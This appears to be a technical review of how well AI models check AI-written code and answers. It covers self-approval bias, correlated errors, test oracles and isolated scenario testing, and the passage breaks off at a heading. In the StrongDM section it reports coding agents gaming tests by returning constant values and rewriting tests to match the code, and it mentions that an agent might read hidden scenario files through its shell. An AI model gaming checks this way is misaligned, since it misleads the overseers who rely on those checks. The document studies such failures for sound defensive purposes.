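In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had several reviewers check the same wrong answers, which the code experiments in fresh sessions did not do. The questions were about medical images, not code.

Six small open models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a new session and without being told who had written them. A statistical model separated any extra leniency a reviewer showed towards its own errors from its general leniency and from how easily each author's errors passed. For all six, the odds of accepting their own errors (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were between 2.32 and 8.53 times the odds for comparable errors by other models. A reviewer that accepts 60% of another model's errors would accept 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

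The reviewers saw no earlier conversation, so they couldn't have been defending an earlier position. The errors seem to come from the models themselves. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, the new answer was the same as or compatible with the earlier one in 79.0% of cases.

The size of the effect may not carry over to code. The reviewers were very lenient, accepting 71.0% of all wrong answers, and in a separate comparison models accepted wrong answers far more often for medical images than for everyday images. A code reviewer can also trace or run the program, while a model that misreads a scan can only look at the scan again.

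Jin and colleagues also found that changing the question could make a model a better judge of its own answers. The model first answers again from scratch. If the new answer differs from the old one, the model writes a narrow question about the image to settle the difference. A new session answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and its response is used to keep or reject the old answer. In a first test, this caught 23.9% of the false acceptances but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. For the Berlin calendar, a similar question would be "What time does the call on 30 March start in Berlin?" A model that had approved "add 168 hours" might well get this right.

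Without such a check, self-review can approve errors and leave them uncorrected. In a test where the model's verdicts guided its next attempt, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved by the model after five rounds. At most 5.9% had been corrected.

### Training on code that the model approved

A model's verdicts can also determine what it is trained on. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studied this with four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. (This is a different Song from the one who ran the planted-error experiments.) In each of five rounds, a model generated programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the model was trained further on those.

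Some runs had no filter, and others used a fixed rule, such as requiring that the program compile. In the self-approval runs, the model scored its own programs, either by how predictable the code was to it or by how much more likely it rated "good" than "bad" as a description. The top-scoring quarter went into training.

Every model ended below its starting score on both main benchmarks, whichever filter was used. In the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder had approved could run, compared with 33.4% of the programs generated without a filter. The two sets of programs came from differently trained versions of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, but it provides no evidence that the filter selected working code. With the compile check as the filter, the paper reports that 89.8% could run. It reports the same percentage for generated programs that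 compiled, so the first figure may be a mistake.

The theory behind the study is simple. If $p(c)$ is the probability that the model writes program $c$, and $r(c)$ the probability that it approves it, the approved programs have the distribution

$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the overall approval rate. If the model approves everything it tends to write equally often, then $r(c) = Z$ and $q(c) = p(c)$. The filter discards programs, but the mix that remains is the same as before, and the next version of the model learns what it would have learned without any review. This is the coin-tossing reviewer again, with a gain of zero.

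The benchmark results don't fit this account well. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside checks, yet self-approval gave the best final score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, for three of the four models. Qwen2.5-Coder started at 37.2% and ended at 12.2% with self-approval, 9.8% with the compile check and 4.3% with no filter. On MBPP+, the other main benchmark, self-approval came first for only one model. No run used a second model as the filter, so the study can't show whether another model would have slowed the decline.

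### Do different models make different errors?

A second model adds most if it is right where the first is wrong. Comparing how often two models agree isn't enough to establish this, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. *Error consistency*, a measure that researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

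Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ erred independently. For two models that are each 90% accurate, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If the observed share is 91%, $k$ is 0.5, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The numerator of $k$ is twice the covariance between the two models' errors, so $k$ measures the same thing as the covariance in the escape-rate formula, but for two authors.

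Error consistency doesn't distinguish two models that give the same wrong answer from two that give different ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It uses the same fraction but redefines both terms for multiple-choice questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o), \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\operatorname{mean}_x\frac{1}{n_x-1}$$

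Here $p_1(o)$ is the probability that model 1 gives to option $o$, $\bar p_1$ is its average probability for the correct option, and $n_x$ is the number of options for question $x$. The observed term is the chance that the two models pick the same option. The expected term is calculated as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would.

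For example, suppose two models answer four-option questions and are certain of every answer. Both are right on 40% of the questions, both are wrong on another 40%, and only one is right on the remaining 20%. Error consistency is 0.60 regardless of which wrong answers they choose. CAPA is 0.70 if they always choose the same wrong option on the questions both get wrong, 0.30 if they do so a third of the time, and 0.10 if they never do. Always choosing the same wrong option looks like a shared belief, while never doing so could just mean that the questions are hard.

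#### Judges and similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judges without an answer key graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

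Some of this extra approval is harmless, because a judge that knows the same facts as the author will recognise more of the author's correct answers. The judge will also accept more of the errors they share. The marks combine both effects, so they don't show how much the false acceptance rate rises with similarity. They do suggest that picking a judge from another developer isn't enough if the two models answer alike.

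#### Stronger models, more similar errors

Shared errors matter more if models are becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 open models by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Errors were more similar in the more accurate groups. They were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easy ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

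Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion by using a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with results for 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

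Choosing models from different companies made little difference. After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often on HELM and 6.6 points more often on the larger leaderboard. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers.

Models sold under different brands may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A team that used one to review the other would have gained almost nothing from paying two suppliers.

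These figures probably overstate how often models share false beliefs. The 33% baseline assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, but people who write exam questions usually include one that matches a common mistake. Errors in the answer key also inflate the figures. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, two models that answer those questions correctly appear to make the same mistake. Such cases could be nearly a third of all errors for models marked wrong on 10% of questions, compared with less than a tenth for models marked wrong on 40%. This could explain part of the apparent convergence among strong models.

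The trend may also be different for code. In Nogueira and colleagues' contest experiment, the stronger models had less in common with the others. A program can be wrong in many more ways than an answer chosen from a list. Both leaderboard studies are also limited to models from 2025 or earlier.

### An outside reviewer for Claude's code

Song also had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 30 artifacts used to compare fresh and old sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artifacts, which contained 150 planted errors. None of the three outside reviewers scored significantly better or worse than a fresh Claude session that saw only the artifact. The table shows the average $F_1$ for Claude and GPT-5.4, both in fresh sessions.

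| Reviewer | Sees the original request | $F_1$, all artifacts | $F_1$, code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 32.3% | 37.2% |

Claude had the highest score on code. Song suggests that the model that wrote the code may understand its structure better, and tentatively recommends same-model review for projects that are mostly code. The evidence is weak, because there are only ten code artifacts and Song didn't test the difference for significance. Across all artifacts, GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude when both saw the request, as they usually would in practice (32.3% against 23.8%).

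Claude's lead also came from raising fewer unmatched findings. In each model's best condition, GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors in the code (40.0%, compared with Claude's 36.7%), but 46.9% of Claude's findings matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% of GPT-5.4's. An unmatched finding could still be a real defect that Claude had left in the code by accident. An outside reviewer should find exactly these defects, but this scoring counts them against the reviewer.

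#### Two reviews from one model or from two

In the first run, one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.006$ after correction for multiple comparisons).

Song's experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer on these artifacts. To check this, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, leaving out one artifact because of a failed session. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, which is not a significant difference ($p = 0.18$).

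The two models' misses weren't independent either. Claude found 56 errors in that run and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 24 in common and found 96 together.

The first run was also the most favourable. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. GPT-5.4 worked through an agent that could read files in its folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. The agent may therefore have had access to the list of planted errors, although none of GPT-5.4's findings mentions it.

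Song looked for the same effect in older public data, in which models had tried to detect errors in other models' responses. A mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than a same-model pair, well within the margin of error. This is weak evidence against the main result, because the reviewing models date from early 2024 and mostly judged responses of a different kind.

#### What outside reviewers get wrong

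A different model also has different gaps in its knowledge. Song used keywords to classify 1,995 false alarms from the outside reviewers and attributed 187 to the reviewer's training. Of these, 136 were claims that a feature or tool did not exist. This can easily happen when the generator's training data covers a newer version of a library than the reviewer's does. A developer can quickly check such a claim by running the code, but an agent that acts on the review without checking it might replace a working function with an outdated one.

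#### An experiment that could separate skill from difference

Claude wrote all the artifacts, so Song could only compare Claude's reviews of its own work with other models' reviews of it. If GPT-5.4 had also written a set, both models could have reviewed both sets. A model that is a better reviewer overall should do better on both. If the models have different blind spots, each should do relatively better on the other's code than on its own. The medical-image study used this kind of design with six models.

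A test would also have to use errors that the generator made itself. Song's experiment used planted errors, which Claude can often avoid, so an outside model had little chance to show its main advantage, catching errors that the author's model misses. The experiment may therefore understate how much a different reviewer helps with real code.

### Panels and majority votes

A vote among several outside reviewers has the same weakness as the vote among Ron and colleagues' programs. It can even make errors that come from a shared belief more likely to pass.

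Suppose half of a generator's wrong programs contain careless slips, which each reviewer accepts 10% of the time, and the other half rest on a common assumption, which each reviewer accepts 90% of the time. A single reviewer accepts half of the wrong programs. With three reviewers who otherwise err independently, a majority accepts only 2.8% of the slips but 97.2% of the programs with the common assumption, so the total is still exactly half. Requiring all three to approve lowers the total to about 36%, but it also rejects more correct programs, and 73% of the programs with the common assumption still pass.

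Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, collected solutions from ten open models in five families on one programming benchmark and two bug-repair benchmarks. The models complemented each other well. In the best case, the number of problems solved by at least one model was 83% higher than the number solved by the best single model.

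A system that collects programs from several models has to pick out the correct ones. One approach is to prefer programs that closely resemble the other candidates, assuming that independently written programs will converge on the right answer. This is similar to a vote, although no model judges the programs. But models often converged on the same wrong program, which the method then selected, a problem Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the "popularity trap". Choosing programs that differed from each other worked much better and achieved up to 95% of the theoretical maximum, even with only two models.

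The method picks several candidates for each problem, and a varied selection is more likely to include one that works, even though an unusual program isn't itself more likely to be correct. Something else, such as a good set of tests, must then identify the working program. A panel of code reviewers could use disagreement in a similar way. If one member objects and the others approve, the objection may point to an assumption worth checking, but a majority vote would discard it.

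Adding more reviewers also brings diminishing returns. When Song added Gemini 2.5 Pro to the pair of Claude and GPT-5.4, the share of the 150 planted errors that at least one model found rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%, a gain of two errors.

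## What can a reviewer find without an outside statement of what the code should do?

Reviewer models from several developers can make quite different errors and still all lack a source for what the code should do. Adding another model to the panel doesn't help if none of them has access to the rule that the code breaks.

### The oracle problem

A checker needs a source for what is right before it can call a program's behaviour wrong. Software testers call this source an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one is the *oracle problem*. The oracle for an addition function is arithmetic. The oracle for a program that calculates insurance refunds may be a contract, a regulation or a colleague who knows the business.

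A reviewer can find some errors with little outside information about what the code should do. Almost no program is supposed to crash, so a reviewer can object to a division by zero without knowing what the program is for. A reviewer can also spot contradictions within the code, such as a function called "newest first" that puts the oldest item at the top. Familiar bugs, such as a loop that skips the last item, can be found because the same pattern is a mistake in most programs.

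Code that consistently implements the wrong rule gives no such sign. Suppose a function estimates the value halfway between two points whose known values are 4 and 9. Linear interpolation gives 6.5, while log-linear interpolation, which interpolates the logarithms of the values, gives 6. Both methods have proper uses, and the code for either can be tidy and free of crashes. A reviewer can't say that one of them is wrong here without knowing which one the users need.

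### Zietsman's circularity argument

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that model review without a specification is circular. The reviewer has only the generated code to work from, so it checks the code "against itself, not against intent". If the generator and reviewer come from the same model family, they also share training data and tend to have the same blind spots.

Zietsman argues that a reviewer from another model family is less likely to repeat the generator's errors but has no more information about what the user wanted. A specification supplies that information, whichever model does the review. Zietsman therefore recommends writing executable specifications first, running them automatically, and using model reviewers mainly for structural problems, such as a half-finished move to a new design.

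Zietsman overstates the effect of correlation by claiming that two correlated checkers together miss about as much as either one alone. This is true only if their misses overlap almost completely. In Song's experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found clearly more planted errors than either did alone.

### Three small experiments

Zietsman tested the argument on Python functions, five per experiment, each with one planted bug. Models reviewed every function five times without a specification. For comparison, Zietsman ran executable scenarios that targeted the bugs. Each scenario gives a starting situation, an action and the required result, and a program checks it. The scenarios caught all 15 bugs.

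The first experiment used five textbook bugs, including an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages and a leap-year function that gets century years wrong. Claude found all five in every run, so this experiment did not support the hypothesis.

In the second experiment, the code was wrong only because it broke a convention of its field. One function divided an annual insurance premium by 365 days even in leap years, and another used linear interpolation where bond markets use log-linear. Claude found three of the five bugs in every run and an error in a calculation of shareholders' stakes in four runs out of five. It missed the interpolation error in all five runs, each time warning about the order of the input data instead and calling the implementation correct.

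These figures come from a second attempt. In the first, the docstrings (short descriptions at the top of functions) stated the correct conventions, so they served as specifications that Claude could compare with the code to find the bugs. Zietsman replaced them with neutral descriptions and repeated the reviews. Some clues still remained, because a reviewer who knows about leap years would be suspicious of a fixed 365.

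Outside an experiment, the docstring often comes from the generator, so it may contain the same mistake as the code.

In the third experiment, Zietsman gave four reviewers five new functions. The table shows the number of runs, out of five, in which each reviewer found the bug. Amazon Q runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two of the four reviewers use Anthropic models.

| Subject of the function | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
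|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final fuel reserve of an aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Boundary of the gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function required a reserve of 45 minutes for jets and 30 for piston aircraft, which reverses the international rule. Only Gemini reported the error. In all five runs, Claude gave the swapped values as the official rule and so judged the code correct. The medical function broke a rule that codes for the external cause of an injury can't be the principal diagnosis, and all four models missed this in every run.

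The table also shows that Claude and Codex found the same three bugs, so pairing them would have added nothing. Pairing either one with Gemini would also have caught the fuel error. No combination of the four models would have caught the medical error.

#### How much the experiments can show

Zietsman calls the results directional, not statistically significant. Five runs of one model on one function mostly test the same knowledge again, so each experiment gives about five data points per reviewer. Small clues in the code can also change the outcome. Amazon Q found the trading-day bug in all five runs when the code included an unused line that hinted at it, but in only two after Zietsman removed the line.

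Zietsman knew where the bugs were and wrote the scenarios to target them, so a perfect score was almost certain. The comparison is therefore between a check written with knowledge of the bugs and a review done without it. A team would have to know the fuel rule before it could write the scenario. If it asked Claude to write one, the scenario might well require 45 minutes for jets, and the faulty code would pass.

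Because Zietsman planted the bugs, the experiments show which conventions a reviewer knows, not whether a generator would make the same mistakes.

### What a reviewer already knows

A reviewer without a specification usually still has general knowledge from its training, which is a partial outside reference. Claude could find the leap-year bug because it knew the calendar rule and could tell from the function's purpose that the rule applied.

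Gemini's success with the fuel reserves also weakens the distinction between model diversity and a specification. Gemini gave a published rule correctly where the other models got it wrong, so diversity did supply ground truth in this case, although Zietsman writes that it doesn't. But a team without the rule couldn't have told which model was right, because Claude was just as definite about the wrong values. The disagreement could only have given the team a reason to look up the rule.

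The circularity is therefore weakest for rules that appear in thousands of public programs, stronger for specialised conventions, and strongest for rules that no model could have learned, such as a shop's unpublished policy of accepting returns for 21 days. If the generated code allows 30 days, another model has no basis for flagging the error. Zietsman considers these private rules the most important case, but points out that a public experiment can't test them.

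A reviewer can look up some of this knowledge during the review. The medical rule is in published coding guidelines, so a reviewer with access to them could have found it. But a reviewer has to suspect that a special rule exists before looking for one, and none of the four models came close to mentioning the rule.

### Silent and mistaken specifications

A specification helps only with the cases it covers. Zietsman gives the example of a list of ten items shown five to a page, where the error appears only when the last page is exactly full. One scenario about that page would catch the error, but somebody has to think to write it. Zietsman also cites a 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues as showing that a complete oracle is impossible for most real software.

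Zietsman sorts the defects that specifications don't catch into five groups:

- cases that a specification could cover but doesn't yet
- combinations of inputs that are too numerous to specify
- faults that depend on the running system, such as a partial network failure
- problems of structure, such as unwanted dependencies between modules
- errors in the specification itself

In the first experiment, Claude found every boundary error without a specification. Boundary errors are among the cases that nobody has specified yet. The result is therefore evidence against Zietsman's claim that a model reviewer without a specification shares the generator's blind spots in those cases. If model review were confined to questions of structure, it would no longer catch these errors.

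When the specification is wrong, automatic checks will always confirm the wrong behaviour. A reviewer that relies on its general knowledge might at least flag the requirement as odd. Zietsman leaves such errors for people to find through user testing and by watching how customers use the product.

A reviewer can be unreliable even with a correct requirement in prose. The judges in Jin and Chen's experiment had one for every task and still rejected many correct programs. Executable specifications avoid this problem for the cases they cover, because the result comes from running the code rather than from a model's judgment.

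### Tests written by the generator

Many teams have the model that generates the code also write its tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output, which serves as the oracle. If the model derives the expected output from the code, the oracle is no longer independent of the code. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) calls this a "circularity of error".

Suppose a shop asks for a 10% discount on orders over 100 euros, but the generator writes code that also discounts orders of exactly 100 euros. If a model writes a test from the request, the test should require a total of 100 euros for such an order, and it will expose the error. If the model has just read or written the code, its test may require 90 euros instead. That test will pass even though it runs the faulty line with the input that triggers the error.

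#### Before or after the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to short programming tasks, and the study kept the solutions that gave wrong outputs, so the errors were the models' own rather than planted. The models then wrote tests, either from the task description alone in a new session or in a conversation that already contained the faulty code.

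Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests that followed the code detected about 14%. The gap was between 8 and 18 percentage points for every model and always statistically significant.

In a separate comparison, where all the models worked in new sessions, adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description lowered it by only another 1.9 points. The models evidently relied on the code once they had it, even with the description beside it. A reviewer that receives both may do the same, so supplying a specification doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will judge the code against it.

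Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests didn't close the gap. Tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation still ran 95% to 99% of its lines on average. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the tests' expected outputs, because tests written with the code in view often triggered the fault without detecting it. High line coverage is therefore weak evidence that the tests can detect faults.

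Even the better tests missed three quarters of the faults. One reason is that the experimenters kept the hardest fault for each task. Another may be that a model that misreads a description once can misread it again in a new session. The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms, in which a test written from the description has the wrong expected output and fails on correct code.

#### Tests that protect a bug

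A mistaken test can outlast the session in which a model wrote it. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) examined tests meant to warn developers when a later change breaks existing behaviour. They took 145 pull requests from three open-source Python projects and planted small faults that the projects' own tests didn't catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests after seeing the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them. The table shows the tests' results on the faulty and correct code.

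| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, several times as many as revealed the fault. In SciPy, for example, one planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

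Part of this imbalance comes from the procedure. As in other tools of this kind, the model revised each test until the test passed on the code at hand or the attempts ran out. The tests that revealed faults were still failing at the end, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. The faults were mechanical changes, such as a different comparison operator, and may not resemble the mistakes a model makes when writing code.

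Charoosaei and colleagues then checked whether the tests that enforced a fault still did so in later versions of the projects. Between 83% and 91% still enforced it at the end of the period studied, and most of the others no longer did because developers had rewritten the faulty code. When someone corrects such a fault, the test fails, and the correction looks like a new bug. Until then, a reviewer who treats the project's tests as a specification will find that they require the faulty behaviour.

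#### Do models miss their own kind of error?

Tests can also miss errors because their inputs don't trigger them. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared errors in contest programs written by models and by people. The models' errors clustered tightly and were much less varied than the human errors. Test suites built mainly with models missed human-written bugs more often than model-written ones. The paper concludes that such tests concentrate on the kinds of error that models make.

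This is weak support for the correlated-error argument, though Zietsman cites it as confirmation. Tests that are better at catching model-like errors would help a team that checks model-written code. If the tests and the code shared a blind spot, the tests would miss the errors of the model that wrote them more often than other errors.

Another result in the paper fits that prediction better. When models wrote whole tests from a problem description, their solutions passed these tests easily but did substantially worse on the contests' official tests. Shared blind spots could explain this, but the tests were also poor, often detecting less than 60% of wrong solutions written by humans.

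Writing more tests of the same kind has limited value. Ma and colleagues estimate the chance that $n$ tests detect a fault as

$$1-(1-p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $p$ is the average chance that one test detects the fault, $\rho$ is the average correlation between the tests, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of independent tests that would be equally useful. If $p$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, then 50 tests are as useful as about 8.5 independent ones and detect the fault 59% of the time, while 50 independent tests would detect it more than 99% of the time. Adding more correlated tests would never raise the detection rate above 65%. The formula is an approximation, but detection rates in the paper's experiments leveled off in this way.

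### What outside references change

Human solutions can supply some of the missing variety. Ma and colleagues gave a model correct and incorrect human solutions to analyze before it designed test inputs, and used a correct solution to calculate the expected outputs. With 50 tests per problem, this method detected 90.6% of wrong solutions, compared with 81.1% for random inputs with equally reliable outputs. Its tests rejected every known wrong solution on 32.6% of problems, compared with 16.7% for random inputs. Human solutions are available for contest problems, but a team writing a new feature usually has no correct solution to consult.

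A written requirement is easier to obtain. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) asked five models to write test oracles from requirements without showing them the code. For ten real bugs in a Java library, the oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test. But the requirements were unusually well targeted, because the researchers derived each one from the difference between the buggy and corrected code.

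#### Critics that read the hidden tests

In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave a reviewer a much more exact reference, the developers' hidden tests. Claude 3 Opus read the tests one at a time and predicted, without running anything, whether an agent's patch for a SWE-bench issue would pass each one. Its predictions of whether whole patches would work had an $F_1$ of 82.1% and an accuracy of 71.4%. When it had only the written issue, or the issue and some hints, its $F_1$ was 47% to 50% and its accuracy was 35% to 45%.

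These scores don't seem to be comparable. The precision, recall and accuracy reported for each set-up fit together only if about 69% of the patches counted as successful in the evaluation with hidden tests, and about 31% in the evaluation without them. If a share $s$ of the patches is successful, a critic that approves every patch has a precision of $s$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

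This gives 82% for the evaluation with hidden tests and 47% for the one without. Claude scored little better in both evaluations than a critic that approves everything, so the large gap is weak evidence that reading the tests helped.

The results for single tests are just as discouraging. Even after Yadavally and colleagues adjusted the critic to discount its less confident approvals, it identified only 10.3% of the tests that the patches failed. A newer model would probably do better, but a critic that only reads a test still has to predict what the code will do. Running the test makes that prediction unnecessary.

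#### Company rules as a specification

In *SGCR*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave a model reviewer at the Chinese company HiThink Research a specification of 140 rules for Java code. Experienced developers wrote the rules, which covered security, performance, code quality and some business logic. On a live project, developers adopted 117 of the system's 279 suggestions (42%), compared with 55 of 248 (22%) from the same model without the rules.

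The paper describes this as a relative improvement of 90.9%, which measures the adoption of suggestions, not defects found. Wang and colleagues didn't count the defects that either reviewer missed. Developers may adopt a suggestion more readily when it cites a company rule. The full system also combined answers from several model instances, so the rules may not account for the whole gain.

These rules also differ from the kind of specification Zietsman has in mind. They state how the company's Java code should look and behave in general, not what a particular change must do. A reviewer could apply all 140 rules correctly and still approve a change that implements the wrong request.

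Wang and colleagues found that rules can narrow a reviewer's attention because the model treats them as a checklist. Their system therefore also runs a review without the rules, then looks up relevant rules to verify what it found. Developers adopted 37% of the suggestions when the model had the rules from the start, 29% when it looked them up afterwards, and 42% when the system combined both approaches.

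## What does judging the running program against a user scenario add?

Running the program lets a reviewer observe what the code does instead of predicting it. If a user scenario also supplies the expected result, the reviewer mostly has to compare that result with what the program did.

### From scenario to verdict

The procedure has five steps:

1. Someone writes a scenario with a starting situation, the user's actions and the result that should follow.
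2. The team stores it where the generator can neither read nor change it.
3. A person, a script or an agent starts a fresh copy of the program and carries out the actions.
4. Software records what happens, for example as a list of actions with screenshots.
5. A judge receives the scenario and the record, but not the code or the conversation, and decides whether the expected result occurred.

codecentric calls its version isolated specification testing. Its sample program is a small website behind a passcode. In one scenario, a user enters a wrong passcode and should stay on the login page, with an error message and an empty field. In another, a user opens an inner page without logging in and should land back on the login page.

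The instructions require the testing agent to report exactly what it observes, because models tend to fill in what they expect, and to pass a scenario only after verifying every expected result. The agent must also start a new browser session for each scenario, since a login left over from an earlier one could hide a fault.

codecentric tried out the judge with one deliberately contradictory scenario, in which the correct passcode should lead to an error message. The agent reported a failure, as it should. This is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the mismatch was obvious. Planting a subtle fault in the program and leaving the scenario alone would be a better test.

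The barrier between the agents needs a test too. codecentric hides the scenario folder from the coding agent with an ignore file, but the agent might still be able to print the files through its shell. Keeping the scenarios in a separate repository would be safer, though codecentric considers that too much overhead for smaller projects.

In this set-up, one agent both operates the program and gives the verdict. If a separate judge works from a record of the run instead, another model or a person can judge the same run again. But the judge can't try anything the operator left out.

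A script could do the judging instead, but scripts are often too rigid. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examines the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. A manual audit of the runs the scripts had passed found no mistakes. But among the runs the scripts had rejected, two annotators found 37 and 35 successful ones, respectively. One had been rejected because the agent used shell commands instead of menus. A model judge can accept a valid result reached by another route, but this flexibility means it can also accept a wrong one.

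### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to other companies' systems, has taken this approach unusually far. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team there, founded in July 2025, whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. People specify what the software should do, and agents write, run and revise it.

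McCarthy's team first relied on tests, but the agents took shortcuts. A function that contains only `return true` passes a narrow test, and an agent can rewrite a test in the codebase to match the code. The team therefore turned to scenarios, which it "often" stores outside the codebase, like a holdout set. Because the team says only "often", it is unclear how many scenarios the coding agents could read.

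Much of StrongDM's software contains agents of its own, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. McCarthy therefore replaced the usual pass or fail with *satisfaction*, the share of observed runs across all scenarios that likely satisfy the user. A model can judge each run.

The software also depends on outside services, including Slack, Google Docs and Okta, which manages employees' logins. The team built simulated copies of six such services, which it calls the Digital Twin Universe. With these it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without fees or usage limits, and test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

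In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), an outside developer, describes visiting the team in October 2025 and seeing working demonstrations of the simulated services and a swarm of test agents. As he understood it, coding agents had built the simulated services from the real services' public API documentation.

StrongDM has released a detailed specification of its coding agent, but not the agent's code, and about 32,000 lines of code for a system that stores agents' conversations. McCarthy's account contains no satisfaction scores, no error rates for the judge, no comparison between the simulated and real services, and no count of the faults that customers found later. The account is good evidence that a team can work this way, but it doesn't show how much wrong code the method lets through. The method may also be expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least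 $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, and Willison doubts whether the method would suit many businesses at that price.

### When the builder and the inspector think alike

*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a February 2026 commentary from Stanford Law School, objects that StrongDM uses the same class of technology to write the code and to decide whether it works. If the builder and inspector share blind spots, more varied tests can't fully remove the risk that both miss the same thing. A human tester makes different mistakes from the programmer, and the commentary argues that testing is useful because of this difference.

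The objection is right that the reviewer and the generator share weights, but isolation still keeps the generator's reasoning and its choice of evidence out of the review. An exact expected result, as in the Berlin example, can make the shared weights almost harmless.

Shared weights matter more when the scenario leaves the standard to the judge. StrongDM does this by asking whether a run would likely satisfy the user. A judge that accepts a call at 10:00 as close enough would count the run as satisfactory.

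How well isolation works therefore depends on who wrote the scenario and its expected result, and on who built any simulated services.

#### Who wrote the scenario?

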